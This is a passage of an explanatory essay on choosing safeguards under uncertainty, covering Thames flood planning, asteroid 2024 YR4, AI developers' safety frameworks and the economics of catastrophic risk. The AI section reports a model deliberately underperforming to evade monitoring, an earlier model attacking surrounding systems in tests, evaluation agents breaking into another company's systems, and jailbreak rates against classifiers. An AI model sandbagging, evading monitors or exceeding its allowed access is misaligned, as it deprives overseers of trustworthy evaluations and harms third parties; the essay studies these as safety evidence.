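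The largest decision is what to do about the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from high tides. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options: improve the existing barrier, improve it and add floodwater storage, build a new barrier, or build one with locks so that boats can pass when it is closed. The timing of work on the defences downstream depends on a measured water level. Work is due when the level with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any year rises above 5.24 metres at Southend-on-Sea.

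According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency monitors changes in the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. It tracks the rate of sea-level rise, the condition of the defences and the number of homes, so growth in the city can also bring a decision forward.

The first full review changed several dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main ones.

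| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for choosing the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan higher defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Favoured options for the barrier | An upgrade at Woolwich or a new barrier at Long Reach | None; all remain open |

The agency dropped its two favourites because a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer. If London had committed to one of them in 2012, it might have chosen an option that later lost its clear advantage. This is evidence for waiting, though nobody will know for decades whether waiting led to a better choice.

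The longer planning time shows a weakness of the method: a town can monitor the sea perfectly and still act too late if it underestimates how long its own work will take. The downstream defences still have to be ready by 2040. With five years of planning, work could have begun in 2035, but with 10 to 15 years it has to begin between 2025 and 2030.

Planners can sometimes gain time at little expense. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* includes a plan to stop closing the Thames Barrier for smaller river floods, which will prolong its life until a long-term option is in place. That option must be working by 2070.

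Adaptive pathways also depend on someone continuing to take the measurements. The Environment Agency added a summary of a 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026, so the reviews have continued so far. The method suits sea-level rise because it comes with decades of warning, unlike a hazard such as the tank at Bhopal.

### An asteroid with a changing probability

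In December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. They had eight years to refine the estimate, choose a control and launch it.

The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent in late January 2025, and on 29 January an international warning network issued its first official notice of a possible impact, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. The figures below, except those in the last two rows, come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

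| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| May 2025 | Ruled out | About 4% |
| February 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The probability of impact tripled in three weeks. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained during the alert that astronomers expected such a rise. They knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere in a long region of space. As observations shrank that region, the Earth filled a larger share of what remained. Suppose the asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere along a line, and the Earth covered 16,400 kilometres of it. The chance of impact would be 1 per cent if the line was 1.64 million kilometres long and about 3 per cent if it was 530,000 kilometres long. The chance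 would drop to zero once the line no longer included the Earth.

The rise was therefore no reason to expect another. At 3.1 per cent, there was still a 97 per cent chance that better data would eventually show a miss.

Astronomers also had limited time to observe. Between its discovery and late March 2025, the asteroid faded by 10 magnitudes, or a factor of 10,000. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. By the time they resumed, only large telescopes could measure the asteroid's position well, and their observations ruled out an impact with the Earth. The asteroid would not be visible from the ground again until 2028.

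### Deflect, disrupt or find out more

The asteroid could still hit the Moon. An impact there could throw out enough debris to increase the number of tiny meteoroids near the Earth up to 1,000-fold for a few days, which might endanger astronauts and satellites. In August 2025, when the chance of a lunar impact was about 4 per cent, engineers from NASA and several US laboratories compared ways to prevent it. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) considered *deflection*, which nudges an asteroid onto a different path, and *disruption*, which breaks it into small, widely scattered pieces. Either could use a *kinetic impactor*, a spacecraft that crashes into the asteroid, or a nuclear explosion.

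The choice depended on the asteroid's mass, which nobody knew well. Infrared observations by the James Webb Space Telescope had narrowed its diameter from 40–90 metres to 53–67 metres, according to NASA. But mass depends on density as well as the cube of the diameter. For planning, Barbee and colleagues used a range from 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes, a factor of 14. The heaviest case had about 5.7 times the volume of the lightest and about 2.5 times the density.

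Their rule of thumb for deflection was to change the asteroid's speed by no more than a tenth of its *escape velocity*, the speed at which loose material would leave its surface for good. A harder push might break it up. For disruption, the change in speed should be at least ten times the escape velocity.

One 72-kilogram impactor in November 2028 would be enough to deflect the heaviest asteroid in the range for most possible impact points on the Moon. The same impactor would change the lightest asteroid's speed by about 2.8 centimetres a second, which is about 15 times the limit for a safe deflection but less than a sixth of the change needed to disrupt it. The impactor might break the asteroid into large pieces without scattering them, which could be worse than leaving it alone.

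| Option | Suitable launch dates | Need to know the mass first | Judgement in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Best in late 2028 | None | Possible, with about three years to build the spacecraft |
| Kinetic deflection | By July 2028 | Great | Impractical |
| Nuclear deflection | Late 2028 | Great | Impractical, because too little time remained |
| Kinetic disruption | April 2030 to April 2032 | Small for the best launch dates | Available |
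| Nuclear disruption | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Small with a one-megaton device | Available |

Deflection was the gentler control, but it needed a better estimate of the asteroid's mass. A reconnaissance spacecraft couldn't have provided one in time for engineers to build an impactor and launch it by July 2028. Disruption could work without that estimate because it could be made far stronger than needed for most of the asteroid's possible sizes. The best impactor could break up an asteroid 81 metres across, and the largest size in the planning range was about 75 metres.

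A nuclear device of about 334 kilotons would have been enough to disrupt even the heaviest asteroid in the engineers' simulations, but only if it exploded 12 metres from the surface, with almost no room for error. A one-megaton device could explode 85 metres away. The engineers still strongly preferred to send a reconnaissance mission first. Their threshold for disruption was a rule of thumb, and their explosion formula was not designed for breaking up asteroids, so disruption may be more sensitive to uncertainty than the table suggests.

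A flyby might also have taught them less about the mass than its cost implied. Buys, Hanner and Barbee (2025), in *Refining Asteroid Mass Uncertainty via Volume, and Bulk Density Constraints*, give a formula for combining the errors in volume and density:

p_m = √(p_v² + p_ρ²)

Here p_m, p_v and p_ρ are the percentage uncertainties in mass, volume and density. Webb measured the diameter as 60 ± 7 metres, which gives an uncertainty of about 35 per cent in volume. Asteroids of this type vary in density by about 26 per cent, so the uncertainty in mass was about 43 per cent. A flyby with a camera and an infrared spectrometer might halve the uncertainty in volume to about 17.5 per cent, but the uncertainty in mass would fall only to about 31 per cent. To reduce it much further, the spacecraft would also need instruments to study how porous the asteroid is.

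### Waiting for Webb

The engineers outlined three possible campaigns. Two combined a flyby with a kinetic disruption mission, and work on the spacecraft would have had to begin in late 2025. The third, which used a nuclear device and a different reconnaissance mission, might have allowed governments to wait until early 2026, when astronomers planned to look for the asteroid again with Webb.

That observation was likely to settle the question. Before it, the asteroid's predicted position on the relevant line was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The Moon covered about 2,630 kilometres of that line, centred near −259,200. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of an impact was about 4 per cent. If new measurements reduced the standard deviation to about 700 kilometres, as they eventually did, the probability would either fall almost to zero or, if the asteroid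 was heading for the middle of the Moon, rise to more than 90 per cent.

The asteroid had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, so any money spent before its course was known would probably be wasted. Spending early was worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss at least 23 times as large as the amount spent, should the asteroid prove to be on course for the Moon. Suitable launch dates for a disruption mission continued into 2032, so a few months' delay seemed unlikely to cause a loss that large.

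Webb detected the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that it would miss the centre of the Moon by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. The Moon's radius is about 1,740 kilometres, so this ruled out an impact. ESA confirmed this in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid won't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

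The argument for waiting is that a cheap and decisive observation was due within months, while the strongest controls would remain available for years. The outcome doesn't prove that waiting was right, because a miss was always the likely result. If Webb had failed to find the asteroid, the decision would have been much harder. The engineers allowed about four and a half years to develop the kinetic disruption mission, so even for the last launch date, in April 2032, work would have had to start around October 2027. Telescopes on the ground wouldn't have seen the asteroid until about eight months after that. Governments would have had to start work with the chance of an impact still at 4 per cent, or accept a rushed project.

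Old survey images may have offered an even cheaper way to refine the estimate. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) report finding what may be the asteroid in images from 2016. Their candidate orbit passes 22,001 kilometres from the centre of the Moon. This differs from Webb's figure by about 900 kilometres, which is close to the margin of error of Webb's figure. Nobody has confirmed the detection, but searches like this have worked before. In 2004, the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had an impact probability of almost 3 per cent, until astronomers found it in images taken three months before its discovery.

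New telescopes will soon find many more asteroids of this size, and most will fade too quickly for observers on the ground to follow. De Wit and colleagues expect the shortage of follow-up observations to limit how fast astronomers can assess the risk. Astronomers will have to decide which estimates to refine, and the asteroid with the highest probability of impact won't always be the best choice. Time on Webb may be more useful on an asteroid with a 1 per cent chance of impact and a launch deadline next year than on one with a 3 per cent chance of impact, if astronomers will easily see the second one again before anyone has to act.

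## How AI developers match safeguards to uncertain capabilities

AI developers rarely have a test as decisive as the one additional observation that astronomers could expect to settle whether an asteroid would hit the Moon. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, and its developer has to choose safeguards before knowing whether it can.

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy for choosing *safeguards*, which are controls on a model or on access to it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The original idea was that if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, meaning it can do a specified dangerous thing, the company has to apply stronger safeguards.

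### From thresholds to safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

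The company tests a model, and if the results don't rule out a dangerous capability, it may treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold for that capability. It then adds safeguards, and senior staff judge whether the safeguards are enough to go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. For each, it gives the case that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to make once a model crosses it.

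| Threshold | What the AI could do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New weapons | Replace one of the few hundred specialists needed to develop a new weapon | The same, even for well-funded groups |
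| Sabotage by AI | Permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe, from a trusted position inside an AI company or a government | AI systems will not do this |
| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or double the rate of AI progress | The same for states and for the company's own employees, including the chief executive |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls for each level. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets developers adopt better safeguards as they are invented. However, compliance is harder to check, because readers can see whether a company has installed a filter but may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment and would like third parties to judge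 the assessments.

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it says it may also pause in others. It argues that if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI development moves.

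That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can say that the other 8 points would exist anyway, and all five go ahead. Anthropic partly allows for this by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument. GovAI thinks it is better to admit such constraints than to leave promises in place that the company wouldn't honor in practice.

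### When a developer can't rule out a danger

Three models show how developers have used precautionary ratings. In the table, *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and *classifiers* are smaller programs that look for dangerous requests or answers.

| Date | Model and rating | Evidence | Safeguards that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models | Classifiers, access controls, rewards for finding weaknesses, tighter security for the weights |
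| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: High, in biology and chemistry | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm | Refusal training, classifiers and monitors that were always on, action against accounts |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical, in cybersecurity | Early tests and expert assessments | Isolated test environments, restricted tools, encryption, monitoring |
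| 1 September 2026 | Astra: Critical | Working attacks on well-protected software in expert tests | Stronger refusals, limited access to cyber capabilities, monitoring of users' tasks |

The precaution makes sense when unnecessary safeguards cost much less than missing ones. If *c* is the cost of the safeguards, *L* the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and *p* the chance that it is, they are worth having when

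p × L > c

Safeguards that cost $50 million are worth having against a harm of $1 billion if the chance of that harm, *p*, is more than 5 per cent. Against a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, they are worth having if *p* is more than 1 in 20,000.

"Cannot rule out" doesn't give a value for *p*, so a reader can't tell a 1 per cent chance from a 40 per cent chance. This matters little when a company is choosing its own cheap safeguards, but more when it wants others to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining that year's rewrite of the policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. The company applied the safeguards anyway, and found that its uncertainty made a weak case for persuading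 governments and competitors to do the same.

### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. By 7 August, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

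The rating rose 25 days later, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

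The expert tests are the stronger evidence, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found. But the threshold refers to "many" important systems, and the examples OpenAI described in that post cover two kinds of software. Extending the findings from two kinds of software to many systems was still a judgement, though probably a reasonable one.

At the same time, OpenAI was dealing with a July incident in which agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believed its safeguards for released products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied monitoring to every training run and test that used tools. A developer can easily leave such a gap if it thinks mainly about the dangers of releasing a model.

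OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. Several layers of monitoring check for dangerous behaviour, and the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule applies the principle behind the precautionary ratings to a single task.

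On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer, and on 3 September it released Astra as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the two thresholds described here may not last.

### The biology trial

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices do laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. Anthropic supported such a trial, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people to do a series of biology tasks with or without help from AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet.

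Only four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the whole series, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of that size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result.

Hong and colleagues combined results from the separate tasks to get a more informative estimate. They found that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less successful to more than two and a half times as successful. A developer that wanted strict safeguards only if AI at least doubled the success rate would still not know whether to apply them.

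The trial is good evidence that the AI models of 2025 did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about people who already have training, whom Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is meant to cover. It also took long enough that, as Anthropic noted, more powerful models were available by the end. The hazard had therefore grown before the measurement was finished, whereas an engineer who measures a rocket motor can expect to launch the same kind of motor.

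A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would take more time and money. Halving the width usually requires about four times as many people, or roughly 600 here. Measuring progress through each step, instead of only completed tasks, would be quicker because it yields more information from every participant.

### Three time horizons for one model

The research organisation METR uses a more general measure of capability, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust.

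Such estimates are fragile when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Analysts fit a curve to its success on tasks of different lengths and read off where success would fall to 50 per cent. A simple version is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, there are ten of them, and β is 1. A model that completes eight has a horizon of 64 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours, so a single task more than doubles the estimate.

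The steepness of the curve matters as much. If β is 2, a model that completes eight of the ten has a horizon of 32 hours instead of 64. Nobody can check which curve is right without longer tasks, which are expensive to create because skilled people have to do them first. A developer could still conclude that the model completes most tasks of up to 16 hours. That may be enough to assign safeguards if the threshold is below 16 hours, but not if it is 100 hours.

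### Thresholds that are hard to define

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that the definition of a hazard can be as uncertain as its size. One condition for crossing the threshold is that AI has doubled the rate of progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means two such gains in the same time, or an 81-fold improvement.

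The July 2026 revision added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it constant. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, yet Anthropic would say that the model is below the threshold. It argues that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of rapid acceleration. One concern is that if the slowdown ended, progress could suddenly double with tools that the company had already judged to be below the threshold.

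Anthropic (2026) also had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of this threshold. In February, it decided that the model had not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which is similar to what the threshold would have required. When a safeguard takes as little work as writing a report, applying it is easier than settling whether a model has crossed the threshold.

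A test may also show less than the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when tests pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has little evidence of such behaviour without that pressure, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Still, a poor score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can produce one deliberately, a problem that vibration tests and soil samples don't have.

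### Safeguards on a finished model

Most of the safeguards so far act on a finished model, and developers have measured some of them.

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes classifiers that check both requests and answers. In a test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to make a model break its rules from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests, or 3,800 per million.

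Training a model to refuse is another option. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone, because a single success could do so much harm. If a classifier stopped nine in ten of the remaining 85 requests, about eight would get through. More would get through if refusals and the classifier shared a cause of failure, as the safeguards at Bhopal did.

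OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful tasks are rare. Suppose 1 task in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful tasks but wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 1,000. Among a million tasks, it would catch nine or ten harmful ones and interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones. Halving the false alarms would help users far more than raising the detection rate from 95 to 98 per cent, but the higher detection rate might prevent a disaster.

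OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to, whereas Sol did in 56 per cent of the tests. This is a good result, but Astra's true rate could still be above zero. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For a hundred tests, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent, which is far too high for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

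Limiting access changes the model itself the least. OpenAI sells Astra with safeguards that block advanced cyber work. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for that work, and it planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. General customers and approved users have the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, also share a model but have different safeguards. A developer can then loosen or tighten safeguards for one group as it learns more, without training a new model. How much risk the restriction removes depends mainly on how well OpenAI chooses the people it trusts, and OpenAI has not published a measurement of this reduction.

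### Changes made in training

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training text. Engineers who follow the order of precedence for controls would try this first, because a model can't output information it hasn't learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, after removing text related to biological threats. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. It also withstood further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

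Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering cut a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering reduced the model's margin over guessing by 33 per cent. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would weaken a model that knows the subject well.

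| Safeguard | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Successful attempts cut from 86% to 4.4% | 23.7% more computing power; 0.38% more refusals of ordinary requests |
| Refusal training | Refusals of forbidden cyber requests up from 59% to 91.5%, between two models | Not published separately |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Not published separately | About 20% of the computing power monitored |
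| Limited access | Not published | Some legitimate users have to wait or do without |
| Removing hazardous data | Far less knowledge of biological threats, and more than ten times the resistance to retraining | Under 1% of training computing power; no loss of unrelated abilities found |

Removing data looks like the most efficient safeguard on these figures, but the rows come from different models and tests. It also works better for some subjects than others. A model doesn't need information about handling dangerous viruses to write good software, but finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one, so removing everything useful to an attacker would probably ruin the model for defenders. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from looking up the information that was removed.

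Developers also have to choose the two kinds of safeguard at different times. A developer has to remove data before training, when its estimate of the model's abilities is least accurate, and can't restore the knowledge for a trusted biologist afterwards. Classifiers and access rules can wait until testers have examined the finished model. Waiting helps when the estimate keeps changing, but it also gives developers a reason to put off the choice until it is too late to filter the data. The case for filtering is strongest for narrow, highly dangerous knowledge that few customers need, and for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since it can't recall them afterwards.

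OpenAI credits some of Astra's improved behaviour to changes in the composition of its training data. It gives no separate figure for their effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the data rather than from later training.

### Safety margins in the EU code

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

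The code's central rule, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, is that companies that sign have to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against them, and use the result to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one it hasn't reached.

The code also requires a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or the safeguards work less well than expected. The code doesn't give a number for any of these, so a company has to choose a margin that suits the risk and justify it.

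The biology trial shows how a margin can change a company's decision. Suppose a company accepts a model if it no more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The central estimate of 1.4 is below that limit, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, is above it. A company that uses the upper end as its margin would have to add safeguards or do more research, and it would still have made no allowance for a better model next year.

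Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, measured in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support it. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. A margin nobody can measure gives little protection, but it is harder for an outsider to say that a company's margin is too small when the policy only calls for an "appropriate" one.

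The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) puts the burden of proof on developers when they choose assessment methods. They often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This tiering is sensible because a weak model that fails every simple test doesn't need an expensive trial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on following the code, has risk tiers for cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a section on deciding which risks to accept.

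### The controls that developers reject

Owners of US nuclear plants publish lists of the controls they considered and dropped. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to do the same for AI safeguards. Anthropic has to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report must cover the safeguards in place, how well they work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, but it doesn't have to list the safeguards the company rejected. OpenAI's posts about Astra likewise describe the protections it chose.

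On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security has to withstand, and explained why in its policy's list of changes. The company said the main danger at that level was many people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to result from a general method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft. It also said that few employees could have stolen the model, so protecting against them would not have changed the risk much.

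A record of rejected controls should include reasons like this one, because somebody can then check whether they still hold for a more capable model. The timing invites suspicion, though, because Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 eight days later. As with NASA's new vibration limit, changing a requirement can make controls count as adequate without making anything safer. The argument about theft seems sound for weapons that novices might make, but it would be weaker for a model valuable enough for a government to steal.

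Without similar records for other safeguards, an outsider can't tell whether a developer left out a control because it didn't work, cost too much or never occurred to anyone. OpenAI's engineers would also need to know those reasons if Astra's successor proved more dangerous than expected.

Companies have a fair reason to keep some details secret, because a detailed list of missing defences could help an attacker. They could still show the list to outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy already provides for reviewers who see nearly all of a Risk Report and recommend further ways to reduce risk. It guarantees a review only if the report both covers a model over the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or if the oversight trust asks for one. Reviewers could more easily recommend new measures if they knew which ones the company had already rejected.

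## Whether staged selection suits catastrophic risks from technology

People developed staged selection while dealing with hazards they could measure and survive. It depends on five conditions, and most of the earlier examples met at least the ones that mattered in each case.

| Condition | Why the method needs it | An example that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A credible upper bound on harm | Analysts can drop controls that cost more than they could ever be worth | Screening of accident controls at nuclear plants |
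| Time to refine the estimate | A better estimate has to arrive before the decision | Asteroid 2024 YR4 |
| Tests that don't cause the harm | People have to be able to measure the hazard safely | The ground firing of the Ares I motor |
| A hazard that doesn't adapt to the control | A control has to keep working as well as it did in tests | Solvent vapour in a workshop |
| A chance to correct mistakes | A team that chose too weak a control has to be able to replace it | Flood defences on the Thames |

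A technology that could kill a large share of humanity may violate all five conditions. This would affect some stages of the method less than others. Listing controls, for instance, requires none of the conditions, while rejecting a control because of its cost depends heavily on the first.

### When the possible loss has no limit

Suppose a control costs *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cause a loss of *L*. As with the AI safeguards, an analyst can reject the control if it costs more than the harm it would prevent on average, that is, if *d* is less than *C*/*L*. If the loss is $10 quadrillion, roughly a century of the world's economic output, a control that costs $10 trillion passes only if it lowers the probability by more than 1 in 1,000. But if *L* has no limit, *C*/*L* shrinks to zero, and any control that lowers the probability at all will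 pass, whatever it costs.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) notes in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that, under a common model of how people value consumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^-1,000,000. With the finite loss above, a chance of 10^-10 would justify spending only $1 million.

An unlimited loss also makes it impossible to choose among the controls that pass. One person may want to delay an AI model because it could cause a catastrophe, and another may want to release it sooner because it could help prevent one. Both proposals would have unlimited benefits.

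In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this problem can arise from ordinary statistics. Analysts have only limited data from which to estimate how widely future outcomes could vary. Allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls fairly slowly, but each further loss does much more harm, because people who have almost nothing suffer most from losing a little more. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* states that, under these conditions, the amount society should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption grows without limit as analysts allow for worse outcomes.

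Nordhaus gives a simpler version. Let *c* be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Suppose the harm from low consumption is proportional to c^(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and measures aversion to risk, and the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. A smaller *k* means a *fatter tail*, in which extreme outcomes are less rare. The expected harm is proportional to

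∫ c^k × c^(1−α) dc

This is finite near zero consumption only if k + 2 is greater than α. The table gives the formula's results, in arbitrary units, for two of Nordhaus's pairs of values. The results cover outcomes from today's consumption down to a chosen lowest level.

| Lowest consumption counted | Expected harm, k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 | Expected harm, k = 1 and α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 0.99 | 18 |
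| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 198 |
| 0.0001% | About 1 | 1,998 |

The worst outcomes hardly affect the answer in the middle column, but the answer in the right-hand column depends almost entirely on how severe an outcome the analyst includes.

Weitzman knew that analysts could get a finite answer by cutting off the worst outcomes, but he objected that the answer would then depend on the cut-off, which nobody knows how to choose. He set his own by putting a price on the survival of civilisation. If that price is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the lowest consumption included in the analysis is about 1 per cent of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, the lowest is about 0.1 per cent. He called the result a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where losses could be unlimited.

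Nordhaus thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad, although real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. He also found that the tail in records of past economic disasters was not fat enough to produce the result, and he used evidence about ancient climates to put an upper limit on warming. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun".

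The historical reply is weaker for a new technology, which has no ancient record. But Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available control can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which control is best, even if the expected loss from them is infinite.

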